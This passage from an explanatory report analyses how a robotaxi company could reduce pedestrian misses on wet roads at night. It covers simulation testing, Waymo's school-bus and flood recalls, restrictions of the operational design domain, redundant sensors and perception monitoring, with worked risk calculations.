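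Track testing is much better at exposing a failed update. If the miss rate were still 5% after retraining, 59 varied runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. The company could discover the failure in a night or two, before months of collecting real encounters.

Simulation can go further by concentrating on the cases most likely to fail. Dietterich explains how to correct for this concentration. Let P(s) be the probability of a scenario s in real driving and Q(s) its probability in the simulation. Each miss then counts with the weight P(s) ÷ Q(s), and

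estimated miss rate = sum of the weights of all misses ÷ number of simulated encounters.

If pedestrians in dark clothes under strong glare make up 2% of real encounters in the slice but 50% of simulated ones, each simulated miss among them counts as 0.04 of a miss when estimating the real miss rate. In Dietterich's example of a runway detection system, ordinary random sampling produced failures in 0.6% of cases and a targeted search in 57%, so studying how the system fails takes far fewer runs with the targeted search.

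The weights are reliable only if the company knows how often each scenario occurs, and the misses found in simulation are informative only if the images are realistic. A simulator would have to reproduce how a wet road reflects lamps and how the camera responds. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for people from the air, illustrates the difficulty. It adds artificial rain, darkness and other disturbances to real photographs one at a time, but acknowledges that a real flood at night combines several, and the taxi's slice is also a combination. Vassilev and colleagues tested detectors mostly in simulation and checked their findings against recordings from a real vehicle. They consider simulated data insufficient on its own for training in high-risk environments.

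The company can do the same by staging some of the simulated crossings on a track. If the detector misses the same dummies on the track as in the simulation, the company can trust the simulation more. It will still need real encounters, but by using both methods it can reserve the 1.5 million km for a version with a good chance of passing.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo, for example, kept its driverless cars on the road while it changed their software to correct how they responded to school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

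Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it off. The recalled behaviour was therefore a planning error rather than a failure to detect the bus, so training on more pictures of buses would not have fixed it. It also shows that an update can make a system worse in one situation.

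The first known event took place on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the cars from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for a bus with active signals. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations became less frequent but did not stop. Austin ISD (2025), the school district of Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received the new software. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School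 Buses*. That is five more in eight weeks, well below the earlier rate even allowing for the winter holidays.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed, so the test did not solve the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2026) says Waymo collected data on the district's buses that month, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals.

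At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in clear daylight on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Correcting the planning error could not have prevented this. A company that checks only whether one known error is gone can miss others that lead to the same dangerous outcome, so it should test for the outcome.

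In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the period since then may be much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

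The dispute in Austin was largely about whether Waymo should restrict its service until the problem was fixed. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a later recall over closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed the fix, according to NHTSA.

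## Excluding the condition from the operational design domain

One round of retraining left the taxi with 0.04 collisions per million km on wet roads at night, twice the company's target. The company could instead restrict the ODD and stop driving in those conditions, permanently or temporarily. The detector would stay as it is, so the calculations below use the original miss rate of 5%.

Excluding the condition works only if the engineers can describe the slice in observable terms, and the company learns of the condition or the taxi detects it early enough to react. The taxi must also be able to avoid or leave the condition safely, and the remaining service must be worth running.

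### Permanent, temporary and partial restrictions

With a permanent exclusion, the company decides at design time that the taxi will never drive on wet roads at night. The company then has to show only that the taxi avoids those conditions, not that it drives safely in them.

A restriction can also be temporary and applied while the fleet is in service. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), proposed storing a description of a car's ODD in software and updating it as the car's abilities change. If a sensor fault shortens the distance at which the car detects objects, the car can keep driving wherever the shorter distance is enough. Colwell and co-authors call this remaining part of the ODD the restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the parts of the design.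 Health monitors report the state of the system, and a manager works out the current restrictions from their reports. Another monitor checks whether the car is keeping to those restrictions, and a supervisor chooses the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Colwell designed this mechanism for failures, whereas the taxi's detector is weak even when every part works. The taxi company could still use the mechanism with the weather as the trigger. It could also exclude wet nights temporarily, until a retrained detector passes its test.

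The mildest restriction keeps the condition in the ODD but limits the taxi's speed or functions there. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Koopman and co-authors to divide the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own driving behaviour, so that a car drives more slowly and carefully on ice. Under the assumptions of Vassilev and colleagues, slowing from 30 to 20 mph would cut the taxi's stopping distance on a wet road from 51 metres to about 26, so a pedestrian detected at 40 metres would no longer count as a miss. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, the lower speed only makes the impact less severe.

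### Conditions that an operator can and cannot exclude

*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project on automated vehicle safety, lists four strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its ODD. The 60 km/h limit below is Warg's example, and the other examples apply the strategies to the taxi.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Build the limit into the vehicle | The software never drives faster than 60 km/h |
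| Check before accepting a trip | The taxi refuses night trips when the forecast is for rain |
| Fix the limit in advance | The map leaves out roads without street lamps |
| Measure during the drive | A sensor detects water on the road |

These strategies work well for night and rain, because the company can look up the time of sunset years ahead, and forecasts and sensors can warn of rain. They don't work for pedestrians in dark clothing, because the company does not choose who is on the road, and measuring during the drive would require the taxi to detect the pedestrian, which is what it fails to do. The company can exclude such a slice only by excluding something broader that contains it, such as all driving in the dark.

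Waymo made a broader exclusion of this kind when it restricted freeway driving after its cars had entered closed construction zones. Freeways are easier to exclude than construction zones because their locations are fixed and mapped. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that in May 2026 the company paused freeway access in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami but kept driving on ordinary streets there.

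A rule can also be too narrow. Suppose the taxi company excludes night driving in the rain, and 30% of the encounters on wet roads at night happen after the rain has stopped. Even with a perfect rain sensor, those 60 encounters would still cause 0.03 collisions per million km, above the target of 0.02.

### The written domain and the model's real domain

According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), an ODD specification consists of statements about attributes of the vehicle's surroundings, such as terrain, weather and traffic. People choose these attributes, and Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that this approach works for physical components because engineers can build a part for a temperature range and check the temperature with a simple sensor. A neural network processes arrays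 of numbers, and its limits need not follow human categories. In one of their examples, a detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, and few engineers would think to exclude murals from an ODD.

Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find where it really works and building monitors for those limits. They would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and no other measure deals with it better. They are unsure how feasible the probing is, and it would need repeating after each retraining because the limits can move.

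Mut, of the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes a system's capability, the set of scenarios in which it works safely, from its ODD. In one example, a system works safely at braking forces of up to 3 kN, but its ODD allows only 2 kN, which leaves a margin. The taxi has the opposite problem because its ODD includes wet nights that its detector cannot handle. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Sauter, Mut and colleagues, extends the idea to impaired vehicles, whose ODD would shrink along with their capability.

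In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the boundary of the ODD from recordings. They treat each operating condition as a point x whose coordinates are measured quantities. For the taxi, these could be the light level and the depth of water on the road. Every recorded condition that counts as inside the ODD becomes an anchor point. It gives a point x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the distance grows. The affinities from all N anchors combine as

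α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Two anchors with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on held-out recordings so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of valid conditions. The bell curves are narrow around isolated anchors, so one odd recording does not add a large region to the ODD. If the researchers have examples from outside the ODD, they shrink the most influential curves until all those examples fall below a fixed limit.

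The method was tested on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a known ODD, using a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid recordings. More than 99% of the test points it accepted were inside the ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. In service, it would probably reject a smaller share of valid conditions, since many of the rejected test points were conditions that the recorded flights never met.

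The method is better than simpler ones at leaving holes in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues excluded one region of the vertical system's data and tested whether points from that region were wrongly accepted. A convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains the remaining data) accepted 55% of them. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region. The taxi's slice is a similar gap, because the detector works on dry nights and wet days but not on wet nights. An ODD with separate ranges for light and water could exclude wet nights only by also excluding all nights or all wet roads.

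But as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method finds where recordings are dense, not where driving is safe. If the taxi has recorded hundreds of wet nights, the derived ODD will include them unless the company marks them as outside, which it can do only if it has already found the slice. The method is more useful for conditions that nobody has recorded. It can also serve as an ODD monitor, because the affinity falls gradually as conditions move away from the recordings, giving the taxi time to slow down before it reaches the boundary.

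Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, instead uses test results that show how likely a perception system is to fail under each known condition. Sun puts these results into a Bayesian network, a model of how conditions and failures depend on one another, and uses it to issue warnings during the drive. This is closer to what the taxi needs, because the boundary depends on where the system failed in testing.

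### How reliably the taxi must recognise a wet night

Suppose the company excludes wet roads at night, and its forecasts and sensors recognise the condition in time for 90% of the encounters. Of the 200 encounters per million km, 20 remain. At a miss rate of 5% they produce one miss, or 0.01 collisions. (All these rates are per million km that the taxi would have driven without the restriction.)

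Most of the other 180 encounters never happen because the taxi does not start the trip. Sometimes, though, rain begins during a trip and the taxi has to leave the road or stop. Suppose this happens 40 times per million km and one such exit in 10,000 ends in a collision. The exits then add 0.004 collisions, for a total of 0.014, which meets the target. If r is the share of encounters for which the taxi recognises the condition in time, and the number of exits stays the same, then

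collisions per million km = 0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.004.

| Recognised in time | Remaining encounters | Misses | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 20 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 84% | 32 | 1.6 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 60 | 3 | 0.034 |

The restriction misses the target if the monitor recognises less than 84% of wet nights. This requirement is easier to meet than a miss rate of 1%, and the evidence is easier to collect, partly because the trials do not need pedestrians. By the same arithmetic that gave 299 encounters for the retrained detector, recognising 18 independent wet nights without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the share is above 84%, since 0.84¹⁸ is about 4%. A monitor that recognises 90% of wet nights would pass this test only about one time in seven, so the company should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

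The trials should reflect when the taxi encounters people. A monitor that takes ten minutes to react to rain may be right for most of a wet night but wrong during those first ten minutes, when people are hurrying home.

The calculation also assumes that the detector does no worse in the 20 remaining encounters than in the slice as a whole. If the monitor looks for water with the same camera, strong reflections could confuse both the monitor and the detector. At a miss rate of 10%, the 20 encounters would produce two misses and the total would rise to 0.024, above the target. The detector could also do better in these encounters than in the whole slice, if the monitor mostly overlooks roads that are only slightly damp and the detector works fairly well on them. The company can check by comparing the detector's misses on nights when the monitor worked and nights when it did not.

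Where the monitor fails also matters. If the company relies on rain forecasts and a leaking pipe keeps one street wet in dry weather, the people who live there bear much of the remaining risk. ISO's rule about specific road users could then rule out the restriction even though it meets the target.

### Leaving the condition safely

At 90% recognition, the 40 exits must cause no more than 0.01 collisions, or one per 4,000 exits. If one exit in 1,000 ended in a collision, the exits alone would cause 0.04 collisions, twice the target, and even perfect recognition could not bring the total within it.

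Brettin and colleagues report that ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, requires an automated vehicle at the border of its ODD to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. They warn that such a manoeuvre can be unsafe. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it, and they judged this response unsafe under their assumptions. The taxi would also be braking on a wet road at night, when a driver behind it needs more distance to stop.

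Earlier warning reduces how often a vehicle leaves its ODD. In Warg's example, an automated truck checks that it is inside its ODD and will stay there. When it detects that the ODD is about to end, it begins to hand control back to the driver. A taxi that compares the length of a trip with the rain radar can similarly refuse trips it may not be able to finish. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce the vehicle's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. Brettin and colleagues explain that under SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, when bad weather arrives quickly, a system may briefly keep driving without necessarily leaving its ODD.

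### The cost in lost service

Suppose wet roads at night account for 5% of the taxi's driving, or 50,000 of every million km, but only 2% of its pedestrian encounters, because fewer people walk on wet nights. If the taxi stays off the road for 90% of this distance, the company gives up 45,000 km of service and avoids 0.086 collisions, or about 520,000 km for each collision avoided.

False alarms add to the loss. If dry nights account for another 25% of the driving and the monitor misclassifies a tenth of that distance as wet road, the company loses a further 25,000 km. Each false alarm during a trip also causes an unnecessary exit. A more sensitive monitor therefore recognizes more of the wet road but also causes more lost trips and exits.

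The company could avoid the recognition problem by not driving at night. That would remove the last 0.014 collisions, and the taxi could finish its trips before sunset. But the company would lose 300,000 km of service instead of 45,000. Counting only this slice, it would give up about 18 million more km for each additional collision avoided.

Passengers who cannot get a taxi on a wet night may drive themselves or ride with someone else, and the target does not count collisions between those drivers and pedestrians. The restriction reduces the taxi's collisions, but whether it makes the street safer depends on how the replacement drivers' collision risk compares with the taxi's 1 in 2,000 per encounter.

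### The flooded-road recall

A Waymo recall in 2026 tested all of these conditions. On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal reports that the flood swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

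Waymo said the defect was that its cars might slow but not stop after detecting such water on faster roads. This was a failure of response as well as perception. The car had already detected the hazard, so a detector that found more floods would not have helped. The car may not have been able to tell how deep the water was, but then it needed a rule for what to do when unsure. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

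Waymo restricted its ODD the same day. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In terms of Warg's strategies, the company had relied only on measurement during the drive and now added limits that it could set beforehand.

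These limits depended on timely warnings. On 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Claims Journal reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any of the alerts about possible flash flooding that Waymo used to plan its response. The interim remedy could exclude only floods that were predicted or were likely at a known place. For other floods, Waymo still depended on the car to detect the water and stop.

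Waymo then widened the restriction to whole cities. By 21 May it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather, because the rest of the world has to. Smith expected Waymo to need more data on such situations, probably from a lot of driving, perhaps with people at the wheel.

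Service took longest to resume in San Antonio. Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, reports that rides resumed in September, more than four months after the flood. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and change the car's route. These changes are the closest thing to a final remedy that Waymo has announced. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists the remedy as still under development, and it is unclear whether Waymo has since filed the September software as the final remedy.

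The changes did not keep the cars out of floods. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in the city on 18 November, and that several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams before the company paused its service. An incident register entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record), adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. So the company knew about the storm in advance but still had cars on the road when the streets flooded.

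Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area rides ahead of more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Keeping cars in the depot prevents them from getting stuck in a flood, but a pause based on a regional forecast also cancels rides on streets that never flood.

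## Adding redundant sensors and channels

The taxi company would lose at least 45,000 of every million km of service by staying off wet roads at night. Adding a second sensor or channel to detect the pedestrians the camera misses would let the taxi keep driving in those conditions. A channel is a sensor together with the software that turns its data into a list of objects.

Redundant sensing works only if the second channel detects what the camera misses and the taxi acts on the second channel's detections without constantly braking for things that aren't there.

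### Duplication, diversity and fusion

The simplest form of redundancy is duplication, such as two identical cameras running the same detector. Diversity means using different physics or different software for the same task. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) gives the example of reconstructing a 3D scene with either a pair of cameras or lidar. Fusion merges information from several sources, identical or diverse, into one estimate.

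Duplication protects well against broken parts. If a camera breaks down in one of every 10,000 hours, two cameras that fail independently break down in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But duplication hardly helps against a weak slice, because nothing is broken. On the wet crossing, both cameras record nearly the same reflections, and identical detectors make nearly the same mistake.

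Running different software on the same images helps somewhat more. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both always fail together. Networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. A different architecture barely changed this, but training on separate images lowered it to about 0.58. Each network was wrong on 9–10% of the letters. These figures imply that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 74% of the time with shared training images and 62% with separate ones.

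Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to avoid each other's errors. The strongest setting brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Letters are far simpler than street scenes, so the exact figures do not apply to the taxi, but the results suggest that a second detector on the same camera would miss most of what the first one misses.

### The joint miss rate

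If the taxi brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it misses only the people whom both channels miss:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(second sensor misses, given that the camera missed).

Suppose the second sensor misses 10% of pedestrians on wet roads at night. If its misses are independent of the camera's, it also misses 10% of the people the camera misses, so one of the camera's 10 misses per million km remains. But the people the camera misses may also be harder for the second sensor to detect, in which case more than one miss would remain.

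| Share of the camera's misses that the second sensor also misses | Remaining misses per million km | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.04 |

At 40%, the taxi fails to meet its target of 0.02, although the second sensor still misses only 10% of pedestrians in the slice overall. The sensor could have the same specification sheet in all three rows.

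The correlation ρ between the two channels' misses gives the same result in another form. If the channels miss shares p and q of the pedestrians, then

P(both miss) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

With p = 5% and q = 10%, the joint miss rate reaches the permitted 1% at a correlation of only about 0.08. The 40% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle and found an average correlation of about 0.25. That was far lower than for networks sharing an image, but it would still be too high for the taxi.

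Safety arguments often multiply the miss rates of two channels as if the channels were independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example of two detectors on different cameras that each find 85% of vehicles, with a 2% chance that both miss one. The 2% is roughly 15% × 15%, and it remains an assumption without test results showing that the detectors fail independently. The paper calls for such results, and for more care when two algorithms share the same input.

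### Measuring how often the second sensor fails too

The conditional miss rate is the share of the pedestrians the camera missed that the second sensor also missed. To measure it, the company mounts both sensors on the same car and runs the channels separately on the same encounters.

To measure how often both sensors miss a pedestrian, the company needs a record of which pedestrians were present that does not depend on either sensor. If it counts only pedestrians whom at least one sensor detected, the data exclude every joint miss and the measured rate is zero. Staged crossings provide an independent record. On real streets, the company could use a third sensor or recordings from a roadside camera.

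To show with 95% confidence that the second sensor misses fewer than 20% of the pedestrians the camera misses, it must detect the pedestrian in each of 14 independent cases that the camera missed, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. At a camera miss rate of 5%, collecting 14 such cases takes about 280 encounters, or 1.4 million km of ordinary driving. This is almost as far as the company would have to drive to show that a retrained detector misses fewer than 1%. Testing on a track is faster because the team can focus on clothing and lighting that are known to make the camera miss pedestrians.

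If the company assumed that the channels miss pedestrians independently, it would seem to need much less testing. It would only have to show that each channel misses fewer than 10% of pedestrians, which takes 36 encounters per channel without a miss. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy can make the taxi safer without much reducing the testing needed to prove it.

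### Common-cause failures and bad weather

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes two supposedly independent channels fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where independence holds reasonably well, in which the sun blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. Software and calibration faults can break that independence. For instance, if vibration shifts a sensor's mounting, each sensor still appears healthy, but the two place the same pedestrian in different spots.

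Sensors that rely on different physics can still share weaknesses. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. They conclude that using different sensor principles can often reduce common factors but not remove them. For the taxi, a pedestrian standing still at the kerb might be such a case.

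Measurements from real roads show which weather affects several sensors at once. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested detectors on camera, lidar and radar recordings from seven kinds of weather and scored how well each found cars, from 0 to 100. A detector that combined lidar and radar scored 76.8 in normal weather and 78.2 in rain, but only 59.3 in sleet and 53.8 in heavy snow. It scored 89.7 in fog, higher than in normal weather, so differences between the recorded scenes matter too. Even so, the low scores in sleet and heavy snow fit the paper's explanation that both sensors receive fewer reflections in severe weather.

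Radar generally copes best with bad weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) describes a radar-only detector that outperformed lidar and camera-lidar models in almost all kinds of bad weather, although those models were better in normal conditions. Fog, rain, sleet and snow block lidar signals and add noise. Heavy rain can therefore degrade the taxi's camera and a lidar together, which makes lidar a less obvious addition, even though it doesn't depend on street lighting.

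In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), a camera model's detection score fell to 0.04 out of 1 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while two radar models stayed above 0.44 in all conditions. The training data contained no fog or light-snow recordings, so unfamiliar weather may explain part of the camera model's drop.

Thermal cameras can help the taxi detect people in the dark because they do not need street lighting. The company would still have to test how well they detect someone in a soaked coat.

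None of these studies reports the number the taxi company needs. They give average scores for each kind of weather, and two sensors with good averages may still miss the same people. Park and colleagues also scored only cars, which usually reflect radar more strongly than pedestrians do. Simulation can hide the problem completely. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds weather effects to simulated camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because it had no validated model of how weather degrades radar. Its benchmark therefore can't show what happens when a storm weakens all three sensors.

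### Acting on either detection or requiring agreement

The figures so far assume that the taxi brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, which Cheng and colleagues call a Boolean OR. Under a Boolean AND, the taxi brakes only if both channels detect someone, so a miss by either channel causes a failure. The second sensor misses 20 of the 200 pedestrians per million km in the slice, which gives the following totals.

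| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if the second sensor misses 40% of what the camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10 | 10 |
| Brake if either detects | 1 | 4 |
| Brake only if both detect | 29 | 26 |

Requiring the channels to agree would nearly triple the number of misses, but a false detection in one channel would no longer make the taxi brake.

Braking when either channel detects a pedestrian causes more unnecessary braking. Suppose the second sensor causes 10 unnecessary brakings per 1,000 km on wet roads at night. The taxi drives 50,000 km in those conditions per million km, so it brakes an extra 500 times. If the two sensors' misses are independent, the second sensor prevents 0.09 collisions with pedestrians over the same distance. If more than about one in 5,600 of the extra brakings led to a rear-end collision, the sensor would cause more collisions than it prevents.

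With three channels, the taxi could brake when at least two detect a pedestrian. But if the third channel also misses 10% of pedestrians and the channels' misses are independent, at least two will miss the same pedestrian 3.8 times per million km. That is better than the camera alone but still almost twice the limit of two.

Voting on a driving plan is harder than voting on whether a person is present. In an example from *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024), one channel plans to stop for a child in the road while the other two plan to drive on, so a majority vote would choose to drive on. Two channels can also disagree when both plans are acceptable, for example if one plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

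Fu and colleagues therefore propose arbitration, which is choosing which channel controls the car at each moment. Their arbiter would check each channel's planned path against every channel's picture of the surroundings, so three channels would give nine risk estimates. The arbiter could then reject a path that looks safe in its own channel's picture because another channel has detected a child there. They left testing the design to future work.

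A fused detector learns how to combine its sensors, and it can learn to combine them badly. Park and colleagues added a camera to a detector that used lidar and radar, and retrained the whole system. When weather completely blocked the camera's view, the new detector scored 25.4, compared with 38.8 without the camera. A version that learned to estimate which parts of the image were reliable scored 38.4. A fused detector also gives a single answer, so the company cannot calculate its miss rate from those of the separate sensors and has to test it as a whole.

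### Three driving systems in the same scenes

Fu and colleagues also looked for evidence that different driving systems fail at different times. They began with more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. A disengagement is a case in which automated driving ended during a road test. Functional insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. This supports using different systems rather than duplicates of one, although the companies described causes in varying detail and some reports were ambiguous.

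The researchers then ran three systems in a simulator: Baidu's Apollo, designed for city driving; Autoware.Auto, set up for parking; and openpilot, designed for motorways. They used ten scenes with random crossing traffic and one with a car turning left ahead. A script drove the car the same way each time, so all three systems received identical scenes and did not affect what happened.

Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot produced 42 output insufficiencies between them, meaning errors such as a missed object, a wrong position or a wrong prediction. Of these, 23 were missed objects: 2 by Apollo, 4 by Autoware.Auto and 17 by openpilot. Apollo was the most capable system overall, but in one scene it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto had detected the cyclist earlier. In another scene, Apollo overestimated the size of the car ahead, while Autoware.Auto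 estimated it correctly.

So a weaker system can cover some of a stronger system's failures. The experiment does not show how often, because Apollo missed only twice, which is far too few misses to estimate a conditional miss rate. All scenes had clear weather and good light, which leaves out the conditions most likely to make several sensors fail together. Apollo used only lidar to detect objects, and openpilot did not use its radar. The systems also ran one after another, so the experiment did not test whether an arbiter could choose between them in time to brake.

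Running several systems at once could itself introduce a common cause of failure. Fu and colleagues saw dropped video frames and missed objects when the graphics processor was overloaded. Two channels that share a computer might therefore both fail at a crowded crossing, where the processing load is highest.

### Cost under a safety constraint

A second sensor costs more than its purchase price, because engineers also have to integrate, validate and maintain it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* proposes a way to cut these costs without trading safety for savings. A design must first provide every required capability, both in normal operation and after specified faults, and enough sensing in each direction around the car. The method then compares costs only among designs that meet these requirements.

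Under this rule, the taxi company would reject a second sensor that left four misses per million km, unless another measure brought the rate down to the target. It would compare prices only among solutions that met the target.

The researchers applied the method to a hypothetical car with 18 components, including eight sensors. The rear camera was the only component they could remove on its own, and they found no pair they could remove together. Moving functions between components allowed more savings. The cheapest design merged part of the rear lidar's function into the front lidar and cut lifecycle cost by 5.55%. This design passed only if the car stopped, instead of driving on, for more kinds of sensor fault, and the saving excludes the cost of interrupted trips or towing.

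All the inputs are synthetic, including sensor performance, safety thresholds and prices, so the 5.55% is not a forecast for any real car. The calculation also treats night and rain as separate conditions, so a design could pass both and still fail on a wet road at night, where the taxi's camera is weakest.

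## Monitoring perception during operation

A perception monitor raises an alarm when the taxi should not rely on its perception output. It can often work with the camera images and computations the taxi already has, whereas a second sensor adds hardware to every car.

An ODD monitor would detect a wet road at night in all 200 of the slice's encounters per million km, whereas a perception monitor should flag only the 10 in which the detector misses the pedestrian. Unlike a second sensor, the perception monitor does not provide the pedestrian's position, so the taxi can respond only in a general way, such as by slowing down.

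Without a monitor, the planning software gets no sign that the detector has missed an object, as *TRIM* (2026) points out in a study of lidar detectors. If the detector misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the planner receives the same list of objects as it would if no one were there.

Monitoring works only if it raises an alarm for most misses, early enough to act on. False alarms must be rare enough for the service to continue, and the fallback after an alarm must itself be safe.

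### How the monitors work

Many monitors check for unfamiliar input, often with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train the autoencoder on the detector's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and others badly. During the drive, the monitor compares each rebuilt image with the original and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Simpler checks can do a similar job. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors for a network that inspects welds on car parts. These monitors raise an alarm for any image whose brightness or blur is outside the range in which the network worked well in tests.

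Other monitors estimate how confident the network should be. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that networks often give high scores to wrong answers. One remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. An ensemble compares several separately trained networks in the same way. Both need several runs per image, and a moving car may not have time for them. A missed pedestrian may also have no confidence score to check, because a detector attaches its scores to the boxes it draws.

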